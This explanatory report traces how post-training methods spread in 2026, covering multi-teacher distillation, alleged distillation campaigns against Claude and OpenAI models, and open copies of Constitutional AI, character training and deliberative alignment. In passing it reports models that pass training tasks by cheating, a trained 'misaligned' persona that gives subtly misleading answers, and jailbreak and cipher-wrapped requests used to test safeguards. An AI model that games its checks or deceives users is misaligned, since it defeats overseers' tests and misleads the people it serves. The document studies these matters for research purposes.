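Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the last column, 0% is the level of the fine-tuned model from step 1 and 100% is the level of the separate specialists, averaged over three domains.

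| Training | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Precise instructions (IFBench) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Share of specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |
| RL in one domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| RL in all domains at once | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
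| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| *A separate specialist in each domain* | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |

MOPD's lead over ordinary mixed training is modest, and mixed training scored slightly higher on the previous year's AIME. MOPD's inventors also ran the comparison themselves. They report that MOPD needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in two of the domains, far fewer than the 150,000 or more that mixed training needed, but these figures apparently leave out the reinforcement learning that produced the teachers.

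MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, was the first large test of MOPD. The method raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the mathematics teacher's 93.9, and its software-repair score from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the teacher's 74.2. The model was further behind the teacher on web search, scoring 45.4 against 51.7, and its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

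### From Xiaomi to other developers

Xiaomi published its report in January 2026, although Lambert thinks the model came out in December. DeepSeek V4 followed in April with more than ten teachers. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek had trained six specialists, fine-tuned a general model on their answers and finished with mixed GRPO. For V4 it needed to change only part of this recipe, replacing the mixed GRPO stage with on-policy distillation.

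It is unclear whether DeepSeek got this idea from Xiaomi. In describing the method, DeepSeek credits MiniLLM (earlier research with a single teacher) and an October 2025 article by the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Xiaomi cites both as well. The two Chinese companies may have developed similar recipes independently, in which case the three months between them are not an adoption lag. The link from Xiaomi to Nvidia is firmer, because Nvidia cites Xiaomi's report among the work it built on for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June.

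Nvidia also reported a problem with its method. Its teams had trained the teachers in parallel, often on different examples from the student's, and the student's answers were then so unlike what some teachers had been trained on that those teachers' feedback was of little use. A short round of SFT on data like the teachers' helped a great deal. On GDPval, a test of professional office tasks, the student scored 28.9 before distillation, 35.3 after distillation without the extra round, and 46.7 with it, close to the teacher's 49.5. The same mismatch may also explain MiMo-V2-Flash's weak result on web search, since the best teacher there had been trained on examples, while those for mathematics and software had been trained with reinforcement learning.

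Nvidia ran the process twice, training some new teachers from the improved student. The student's score on Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 44.5 to 54.0, above the teacher's 50.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student closed only one point of its 6.5-point gap with its teacher. Nvidia's explanation is that this teacher had learned new lines of reasoning from extra data, and a student can't be graded on reasoning it never writes. MOPD seems to work best for choices the student already makes sometimes.

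Within about two months of DeepSeek V4's release, Nvidia had trained its reasoning teacher on data that included more than 500,000 mathematics solutions written by V4. In this case an American company took both a method and training data from Chinese open-weight developers.

Later in the year, the method reached companies with fewer resources. In July, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) described merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists in August, and *Micius-Flash* (2026), an engineering model, used four in November. Nvidia kept the method for its next models in October, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The method also works at a much smaller scale. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), also from October, describes 4-billion-parameter teachers and a 0.8-billion-parameter student that reads scanned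 documents.

By August, *Open-MOPD* (2026) had given researchers a small version to study, which combined teachers for mathematics, programming and instruction-following on eight processors. In November, *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) offered an open recipe for a 9-billion-parameter model that also handles images, and described on-policy distillation as a standard stage for small models. If *Open-MOPD* counts as a working public copy, the reproduction lag was about seven months, longer than the five months Nvidia took to use the method in a very large model.

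Developers still disagree about how many possible next tokens to use when comparing the student with the teacher. DeepSeek compares their probabilities for every possible token because it found that comparing only one was noisy and often unstable. Nvidia found that broader comparisons brought no improvement and gave consistently worse results on some practical tasks. The OvisOCR3 team had more success comparing several likely tokens, perhaps because its student was so small.

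Not every developer has adopted MOPD. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5 (February) used SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with no mention of MOPD. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 in June, but combined them by fine-tuning on their answers and then ran more reinforcement learning, which is closer to R1. Timbers was not sure how much better on-policy distillation is than this simpler approach. In Ma and colleagues' table, on-policy distillation achieved 94% of the specialists' gain and the simpler approach 82%, but Microsoft's final round of reinforcement learning could make up some of that difference.

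### Why fully open recipes fell behind

In their Interconnects discussion in the summer of 2026, Lambert and Timbers argued that fully open recipes had diverged from frontier practice since Tülu 3. Tülu 3 was simpler than the large companies' recipes but achieved similar results. Olmo 3 kept Tülu 3's three stages while R1, and then recipes with many specialists, changed the companies' methods. Lambert no longer considers a three-stage recipe representative, especially for models that use tools.

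They attribute this mainly to the size of the organisation. Timbers says that MOPD takes only a few changes to an existing reinforcement-learning program. Producing the teachers is harder, because each needs its own data, checks and experiments. A large company can assign a team to each teacher. Lambert said that Olmo 3 had already strained Ai2's ability to organise the work. Its staff could not run ten such efforts at once, so they refined a single sequence of stages.

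The companies' reports make this plausible. Xiaomi prepared about 120,000 programming tasks for its coding teacher and ran more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once. A single DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of such environments. Nvidia's report describes separate training for software engineering, office work, web search, conversation, safety and several other areas. Lambert would like Nvidia to publish the teachers so that outside researchers could study the final stage without first building the earlier ones.

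Both men know Ai2 from the inside, but Lambert concedes that papers never state how a company's structure shapes its recipe, so this part is his inference. The August and November projects also show that small groups can manage MOPD with three or four teachers, though their versions are narrower than the large companies'. Ai2 may not have lost much by using a simpler recipe. Lambert doubts that a recipe led by reinforcement learning, like R1's, would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3, and DeepSeek's own comparison of distillation with direct training supports this view.

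### What closed developers do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published recipes in comparable detail. Outsiders do not know whether they train specialists and merge them, how many they use, or whether they did so before Xiaomi described it. The coding company Cursor appears to have used the technique for its closed Composer model, which Lambert says was trained with on-policy distillation combined with other rewards. He has also found that the split of computing power between pretraining and post-training is one of the hardest things to get the leading companies to share, because it would reveal where they expect progress.

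Even the published recipes are incomplete. Lambert warns that companies choose what to describe, so Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 may be closer to the other 2026 recipes than their reports suggest. Both reports recommend changing the randomness of the model's answers during reinforcement learning, but according to Timbers, one advises lowering it as training proceeds and the other advises raising it.

The dates in this history are therefore dates of publication, and they cannot show who used a method first.

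## By what routes do methods travel, and what stays behind?

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024 and Olmo 2, a fully open model, a month later. Asked on Interconnects how the post-training had moved from Tülu 3 to Olmo 2, Lambert said, "We just applied the recipe." Ai2 had the same staff, data and code for both models. An outside developer usually gets only some of these, and which ones depends on the route.

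### Papers and technical reports

A paper can spread an algorithm within days, as TinyZero showed after DeepSeek described R1-Zero. Papers are less useful for learning about training data, failed experiments and the reasons for particular settings, because companies choose how much of that to publish.

Developers may be publishing less about post-training. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, which may explain part of the drop, and the index also covers much besides post-training, such as energy use. The decline is not universal, since Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia published detailed reports in 2026.

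New Chinese rules could change that. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26. Companies must already register certain transfers, such as licensing a listed technology abroad. It is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model, and so whether publishing weights would require permission.

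### Shared data

In April 2022, a month after OpenAI described InstructGPT, Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta included the harmlessness comparisons when it trained the safety reward model for Llama 2, released in July 2023. A frontier developer's judgements about harmful answers thus influenced a competitor's open-weight model 15 months later.

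Nvidia's HelpSteer2, from June 2024, is smaller, with about 10,000 pairs of answers. Paid annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. The licence allows commercial use, and because people made the ratings, a company could use them without worrying about OpenAI's ban on using its output to train competing models. That ban was a concern with UltraFeedback, which relied on GPT-4's ratings.

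Shared comparisons go out of date, however, and Anthropic's annotators were choosing between answers from models of 2022.

### Training libraries

Libraries, which are ready-made code that developers can call from their own programs, save outsiders from solving the engineering problems that made RLHF difficult. Hugging Face's TRL library covers supervised fine-tuning, reward models, PPO and DPO, and the company added GRPO in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook, from November 2023, contains the complete training settings for Zephyr, and Ai2 reused those settings for Tülu 2.

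OpenRLHF and verl are meant for larger runs. OpenRLHF can place PPO's four networks on separate processors, and it uses specialised software to speed up generating answers, the step that had slowed Meta down. Engineers at the Chinese company ByteDance published verl in late 2024, and the TinyZero group built its project on verl a few months later. The group could test DeepSeek's idea within days partly because it didn't have to write the training software first.

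These libraries make a published method easy to try, but none of them supplies good prompts or reliable checks for a new domain. The result still depends heavily on the data.

### Released weights

Starting from someone else's weights is the easiest way to get the results of post-training without repeating it. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model inherits its skills, refusals and gaps, while one who starts from the pretrained version has to do the post-training themselves.

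Alibaba's Qwen had 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads from the site in the year to February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. Licensing probably helps, since 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. The think tank uses these figures to argue for more American open releases. They show how many developers build on Qwen, but not how many keep its safety training or add their own.

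Developers can also use released weights to judge answers. Together with HelpSteer2, Nvidia released a 340-billion-parameter reward model that it had trained on the dataset's ratings. Other developers could then score answers with that model without hiring annotators, and Nvidia could not revoke access to copies they had already downloaded.

### People

Some knowledge of post-training isn't written down. Lambert said on Interconnects that companies and non-profits ask him for advice, and that he doesn't know how to help unless he spends 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe. He added that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study.

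Hiring is one way to get that kind of help. Lambert recruited Timbers to Ai2 after interviewing him in December 2024, and they worked on post-training recipes together. By the summer of 2026 Lambert had left, and Timbers recorded their conversation on his own last day. Losing two people who knew the recipe well is a more serious setback for a small institute than for a large company, though it does not prove that work on Olmo has stalled. The data and code remain public, and Lambert is preparing a book and a course on post-training, so other developers may benefit from the expertise Ai2 has lost.

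### The outputs of closed models

Outsiders can also distil closed models, as the Alpaca and Vicuna teams did in 2023. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese developers of doing this secretly and on a far larger scale.

In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output, according to Just Security. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter also claimed Chinese developers now combine generated data with large-scale cleaning and preference training.

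Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer commercially in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment and request data, and in some cases information from other firms. The request data for one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of another fitted MiniMax's published plans.

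DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude was small in scale but notable. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which made it a reward model, and write answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. DeepSeek probably wanted those answers to train its own models to avoid such subjects. If so, it was using a competitor's model to teach behaviour the competitor had not intended.

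Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) raised the figure for Alibaba and described campaigns by seven Chinese developers, with totals for five of them. The periods differ in length, so the last column gives each total as a daily average.

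| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

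The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them together would double-count. The other two companies were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to American models.

Many of the alleged requests were for more than answers to collect. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments, and that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to filter training data. If so, Claude did several jobs that a large company assigns to separate teams. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards don't carry over to the copies.

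Outsiders can't check most of this, because the account records belong to Anthropic. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these developers, supports export controls on chips and presents distillation as a reason to keep those controls. Still, its claims are specific, and US government agencies later named five of the same seven companies.

### The claims about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

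Accusations about particular models are harder to support than those about accounts. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he described an internal system for switching between ways of reaching American models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. That is consistent with training on Claude's output, but a developer could have collected some of the many Claude conversations on the web without opening an account.

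Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers said there was no evidence for the charge, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report also does not fully support Kratsios. It describes Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, but the vast majority went to Opus models, not to Fable.

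OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. It had detected a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began on 1 July. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted up to 16,000 requests of one type from more than 4,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI believed a core group was associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to it, and it said nobody had broken into its systems. The peak came more than a week after Kimi K3's release, so those requests can't explain how good the model was at launch.

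The claim about GLM-5.2 is weaker still. Researchers at Graphistry, which tested the model on security investigations, suggested it "may be" an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar scores can't establish where a model's training data came from, and GLM-5.2 scored far below both models on CAISI's private programming test. A later academic paper on the theft of reasoning from American models also implicated Kimi and GLM-5.2, according to The Stack, but the claim about GLM-5.2 is still an allegation.

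### What the accused and the governments did

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Critics of the American companies add that those companies have often been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

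At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

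In April, Kratsios of the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

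The agencies also suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that sanctions were possible. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had still not added any of the developers over distillation to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies. On 16 November the government instead acted on computing power, with rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

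### How much distillation can explain

The alleged volumes are large enough to matter for post-training. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are about 25 times the number of prompts in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, though this somewhat overstates the difference because one long programming task can take many exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be modest for teaching general skills, but UltraFeedback produced a useful reward model with fewer than half as many prompts. Anthropic says its own research produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the developers had collected, but it gives no figures.

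ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is right, it is rough evidence that distillation helps, since a company with good reason to judge this correctly expected to progress more slowly without it.

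There are also good reasons to doubt that distillation is the main explanation. Kratsios himself acknowledged in April that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The 2023 imitation study suggests that distillation doesn't make up for a weak pretrained model, and developers can't copy another model's pretraining through a chat interface. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, so if Opus was its main teacher, Moonshot must have added something of its own.

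Claude's answers also cannot account for the methods that Chinese developers described first, such as Xiaomi's multi-teacher on-policy distillation. China also has plenty of researchers. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes.

Distillation probably accounts for a substantial part of the recent catch-up in programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted, and for much less of the catch-up in other skills. No public figure separates the effect of distillation from that of the developers' own work. Their next models may soon provide better evidence. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If distillation is central to how these companies work, those models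 should fall noticeably further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot first offered in October, is not a fair test, because data collected before the safeguards would still have been available.

### What stays behind

Companies rarely share the new human preference data they pay for. Meta, for example, did not release its comparisons for Llama 2. Lambert guesses on Interconnects that leading companies still use some human judgements, but outsiders can't tell how much difference these make.

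Feedback from real use is harder to copy. A company that runs its own service can learn from what people ask, where they give up and which answers they correct. People who download a model and run it themselves normally send nothing back, so open-weight developers have a reason to run services as well. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to gather developers' sessions and replay them through Claude. That suspicion is consistent with the value of such sessions for training.

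Training environments are partly portable. A developer can publish the code for a programming task and its tests, and a closed model can help write more. But developers still need machines and engineers to run thousands of environments at once and to find the tasks that a model can pass by cheating. They have to repeat that search whenever the model gets better at cheating, so an environment published a year ago may no longer be safe to train on.

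Computing power may now be the tightest limit on the Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a method came out just after one release, Moonshot might then not ship it for a year, even if its researchers had it working within a week.

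## How long did methods aimed at safety take to be copied?

Most of the methods described so far make a model more useful. Constitutional AI, character training, deliberative alignment and safety classifiers are meant mainly to control what a model will do or say. Outsiders copied two of these within about four months but took more than a year to copy the other two. Most of the copies reproduce only part of the original method, on much smaller models.

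### Constitutional AI

RLHF needs people to judge which answers are harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described Anthropic's two-stage method, in which a language model makes those judgments using a short list of written principles.

The first stage begins with a model trained only to be helpful. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an (invented) app. Anthropic then gives the model a standard instruction to explain how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model's critique is that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Anthropic next instructs the model to rewrite its answer without the harmful content. In the rewrite, the model calls hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble. Anthropic discards the first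 answer and the critique, and uses the request and the rewritten answer as an example for SFT.

Anthropic started with 182,831 requests meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote about a quarter of them, and a language model wrote the rest. The answer to each request went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using one of 16 principles picked at random. The first revision usually removed most of the harm.

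The second stage replaces the human comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to a harmful request. A feedback model reads both alongside one of the principles and gives a probability to each of the choices "A" and "B". The training target for the reward model is

t = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives A 60% and B 15%, the target t is 0.8. The reward model fits this target best when it scores A higher than B by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. If a human simply chose A, t would be 1, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded targets. The rest of the stage is ordinary RLHF. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, so the method replaced human labels only for harm.

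Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The people who labelled the older model's training data had tended to reward dodging. Some overtrained versions of the new model told users who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

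### Copies on small models

An open method related to Constitutional AI appeared within five months of it. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) introduced Dromedary, a model trained with 16 written principles and very little human annotation. Dromedary isn't a copy of Constitutional AI, because the team left self-critique and reinforcement learning for future work.

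AI feedback also spread without the safety part. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. UltraFeedback came out ten months after Constitutional AI, and its scores did not cover harm.

The first full public recipe for Constitutional AI seems to be Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, published on 1 February 2024, 14 months after the original paper. Hugging Face had Mistral 7B Instruct, an open-weight chat model with few safeguards, answer requests from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then critique and revise its answers using principles from Anthropic's published list. This produced about 21,300 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and as many pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO).

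Hugging Face used a simpler second stage than Anthropic's, pairing each revised answer with the original and treating the revision as better, so no model had to judge the pairs. On ten requests held back from training, the resulting model avoided undesirable content every time, while a model trained without the constitutional data avoided it five times. With a well-known jailbreak prompt added, the first model avoided it five times and the second once. These results are encouraging, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training data.

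The DPO stage didn't change any of these counts. The model card, Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, also suggests that DPO ran too long. The loss on unseen comparisons fell from 0.69 to 0.50 soon after the first pass through the data, then rose to 0.63 by the end of the third. The share of pairs the model ranked correctly stayed at about 67%, so the later passes mostly made it more confident in its wrong rankings.

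Hugging Face found no significant loss of helpfulness, but Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, found one when repeating the method on Llama 3-8B, with GPT-4o choosing between answers in the second stage. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Some answers ended in a loop of polite goodbyes, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training. Zhang concluded that small models may be too weak to improve themselves this way. Hugging Face's success with a model of nearly the same size suggests that cleaner data might have been enough.

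How well self-critique works also depends on the model. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested it on models whose refusals had first been suppressed by an edit to their weights. Models based on Llama removed most of the harm from their answers, while Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to detect the harm in theirs. The edit had also lowered Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5's scores more on tests of knowledge and morality, which may explain part of the difference.

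Alibaba used a version of Constitutional AI in Qwen2, released in June 2024, 18 months after Anthropic described the method. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the company had a language model write answers that either followed a set of principles or departed from them, then used these answers as training examples and preference pairs. Alibaba kept the written principles but dropped the step in which the model critiques and revises its own answers. The lag would be 14 months if Hugging Face's demonstration model counted as adoption.

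### Constitutions from outside the large companies

Some later developers copied the method but wanted different principles. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model built around the constitution of Public AI rather than a company's constitution. Public AI is an open project that anyone can contribute to. The model's developers call alignment to this constitution an aspiration and don't claim the model fully follows it.

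Apertus, a fully open model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, has a charter based on Switzerland's constitutional values and democratic traditions. *Apertus* (2025) contains the first version of the charter, from August 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) describes a training stage devoted to the charter.

In that stage, the model answers a request, and a judge model reads the answer and the charter and writes advice on following the charter better. The trainers then calculate how probable each token of the answer would have been with the advice included in the request. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when given the request alone. The model with the advice acts as a teacher for the model without it, much as a specialist does in multi-teacher distillation. The stage used 8,354 requests and took two hours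 on 128 processors.

Xu and colleagues chose a Qwen model as the judge. When the 8-billion-parameter Apertus wrote the advice itself, it scored 73.2% for following the charter, up from 67.4%, but its mathematics score fell by about 3%. The higher charter score counts against Zhang's idea that models of this size can't usefully criticise themselves.

The team released the larger, 70-billion-parameter model without this training stage because the model had become worse at mathematics in trials. They later traced this to two training programs that had used inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the stage raised the charter score by 2.4%, much less than the gain of about ten points in the smaller model.

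Better charter scores don't necessarily mean safer behaviour. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that the charter stage did not significantly change any failure rate measured in the smaller model. For example, 98% of the replies that contained stereotypes stayed as they were.

### Character training

On 8 June 2024, Anthropic described character training as a way to give Claude traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It said the method built on Constitutional AI, but did not publish the full procedure. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 months later, in November 2025, with what it calls the first open version, including code, data and trained models. Its four authors include Lambert and an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had already used the method for Claude 3, released in March 2024, so the lag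 is 20 months if counted from first use.

Their version has three stages.

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger open-weight model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers requests with the constitution in front of it. The smaller model answers the same requests without it. DPO then trains the smaller model to prefer the larger one's answers.
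3. The newly trained model writes about itself, for example in the form of an encyclopedia biography, and holds conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 of these texts strengthens the persona.

Maiya and colleagues made eleven personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, one devoted to human flourishing, and one misaligned. They trained each into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

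To test how deep the change went, they told the models to drop any role and answer naturally, using eight different instructions. A separate classifier identified the persona from the answer more often with the trained models than with models that had only been given a description of the persona. Those models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications.

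| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The third stage made the personas more stable. Most personas had little effect on general ability, but the misaligned one lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9. The researchers think the drop may be intended, because that persona's constitution calls for subtly misleading answers.

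These tests measure how consistently a model keeps its character, which is only partly about safety. The developers of all three models had already post-trained them. When a user asked Llama where to buy steroids, the original model and the example personas all declined, each in its own way. The experiment also shows that the method instils malice as readily as kindness. GLM 4.5 Air both taught the personas and judged some of the results, so human judges would be a useful check.

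In late 2025, Maiya and colleagues wrote that the best open recipes still aimed only at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These recipes had therefore gone more than 17 months without adopting the method. Companies that don't publish their recipes may have adopted it sooner.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI described deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method teaches a reasoning model the content of a safety policy and trains it to consider that policy before it answers. In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training examples, and the finished model doesn't have to refer to them.

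OpenAI first gave a reasoning model requests with the relevant parts of the policy, and had it reason about how the policy applied. A judge model, which could also read the policy, selected good examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the requests and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that the model had to recall the rules itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that scored answers against the policy. In OpenAI's best-known example, a user hides a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple cipher. The model decodes it, recalls the rule against helping with crime and declines.

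Outsiders could try something similar to OpenAI's method once DeepSeek-R1 gave them an open model that reasoned at length. SafeChain, from February 2025, consists of about 40,000 requests with safe answers and the reasoning behind them. An R1 model wrote the answers and Meta's classifier Llama Guard filtered them, but no written policy guided the reasoning. STAR-1, from April, has only 1,000 examples but is closer to OpenAI's method because its reasoning refers to explicit safety policies. STAR-1 reports that fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these examples improved results on four safety tests by an average of 40% and reduced reasoning performance by about 1%.

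RealSafe-R1 appeared in the same month. The 7-billion-parameter version started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Its safety training used about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak attempts, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026).

All three projects used supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to the first half of OpenAI's method, but left out the reinforcement learning. None had OpenAI's full internal policy. If STAR-1 counts as a partial copy, the reproduction lag is four months.

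Deliberative alignment reached an open-weight model intended for general use in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss and said that it had used the method in training. This was eight months after the method was described, but OpenAI was using its own method. Outsiders got a model with the trained behaviour, but not the examples used to produce it. Few developers describe their safety training in enough detail to tell deliberative alignment from ordinary training on refusals, so it is hard to date when another large developer adopted it.

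### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens what users send, what the main model answers, or both. OpenAI offered one to its customers in 2022 and described it that August, but did not release the weights. In December 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama Guard, a version of its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that labels text as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. The list of harms is part of the input, so users can change it without retraining the classifier.

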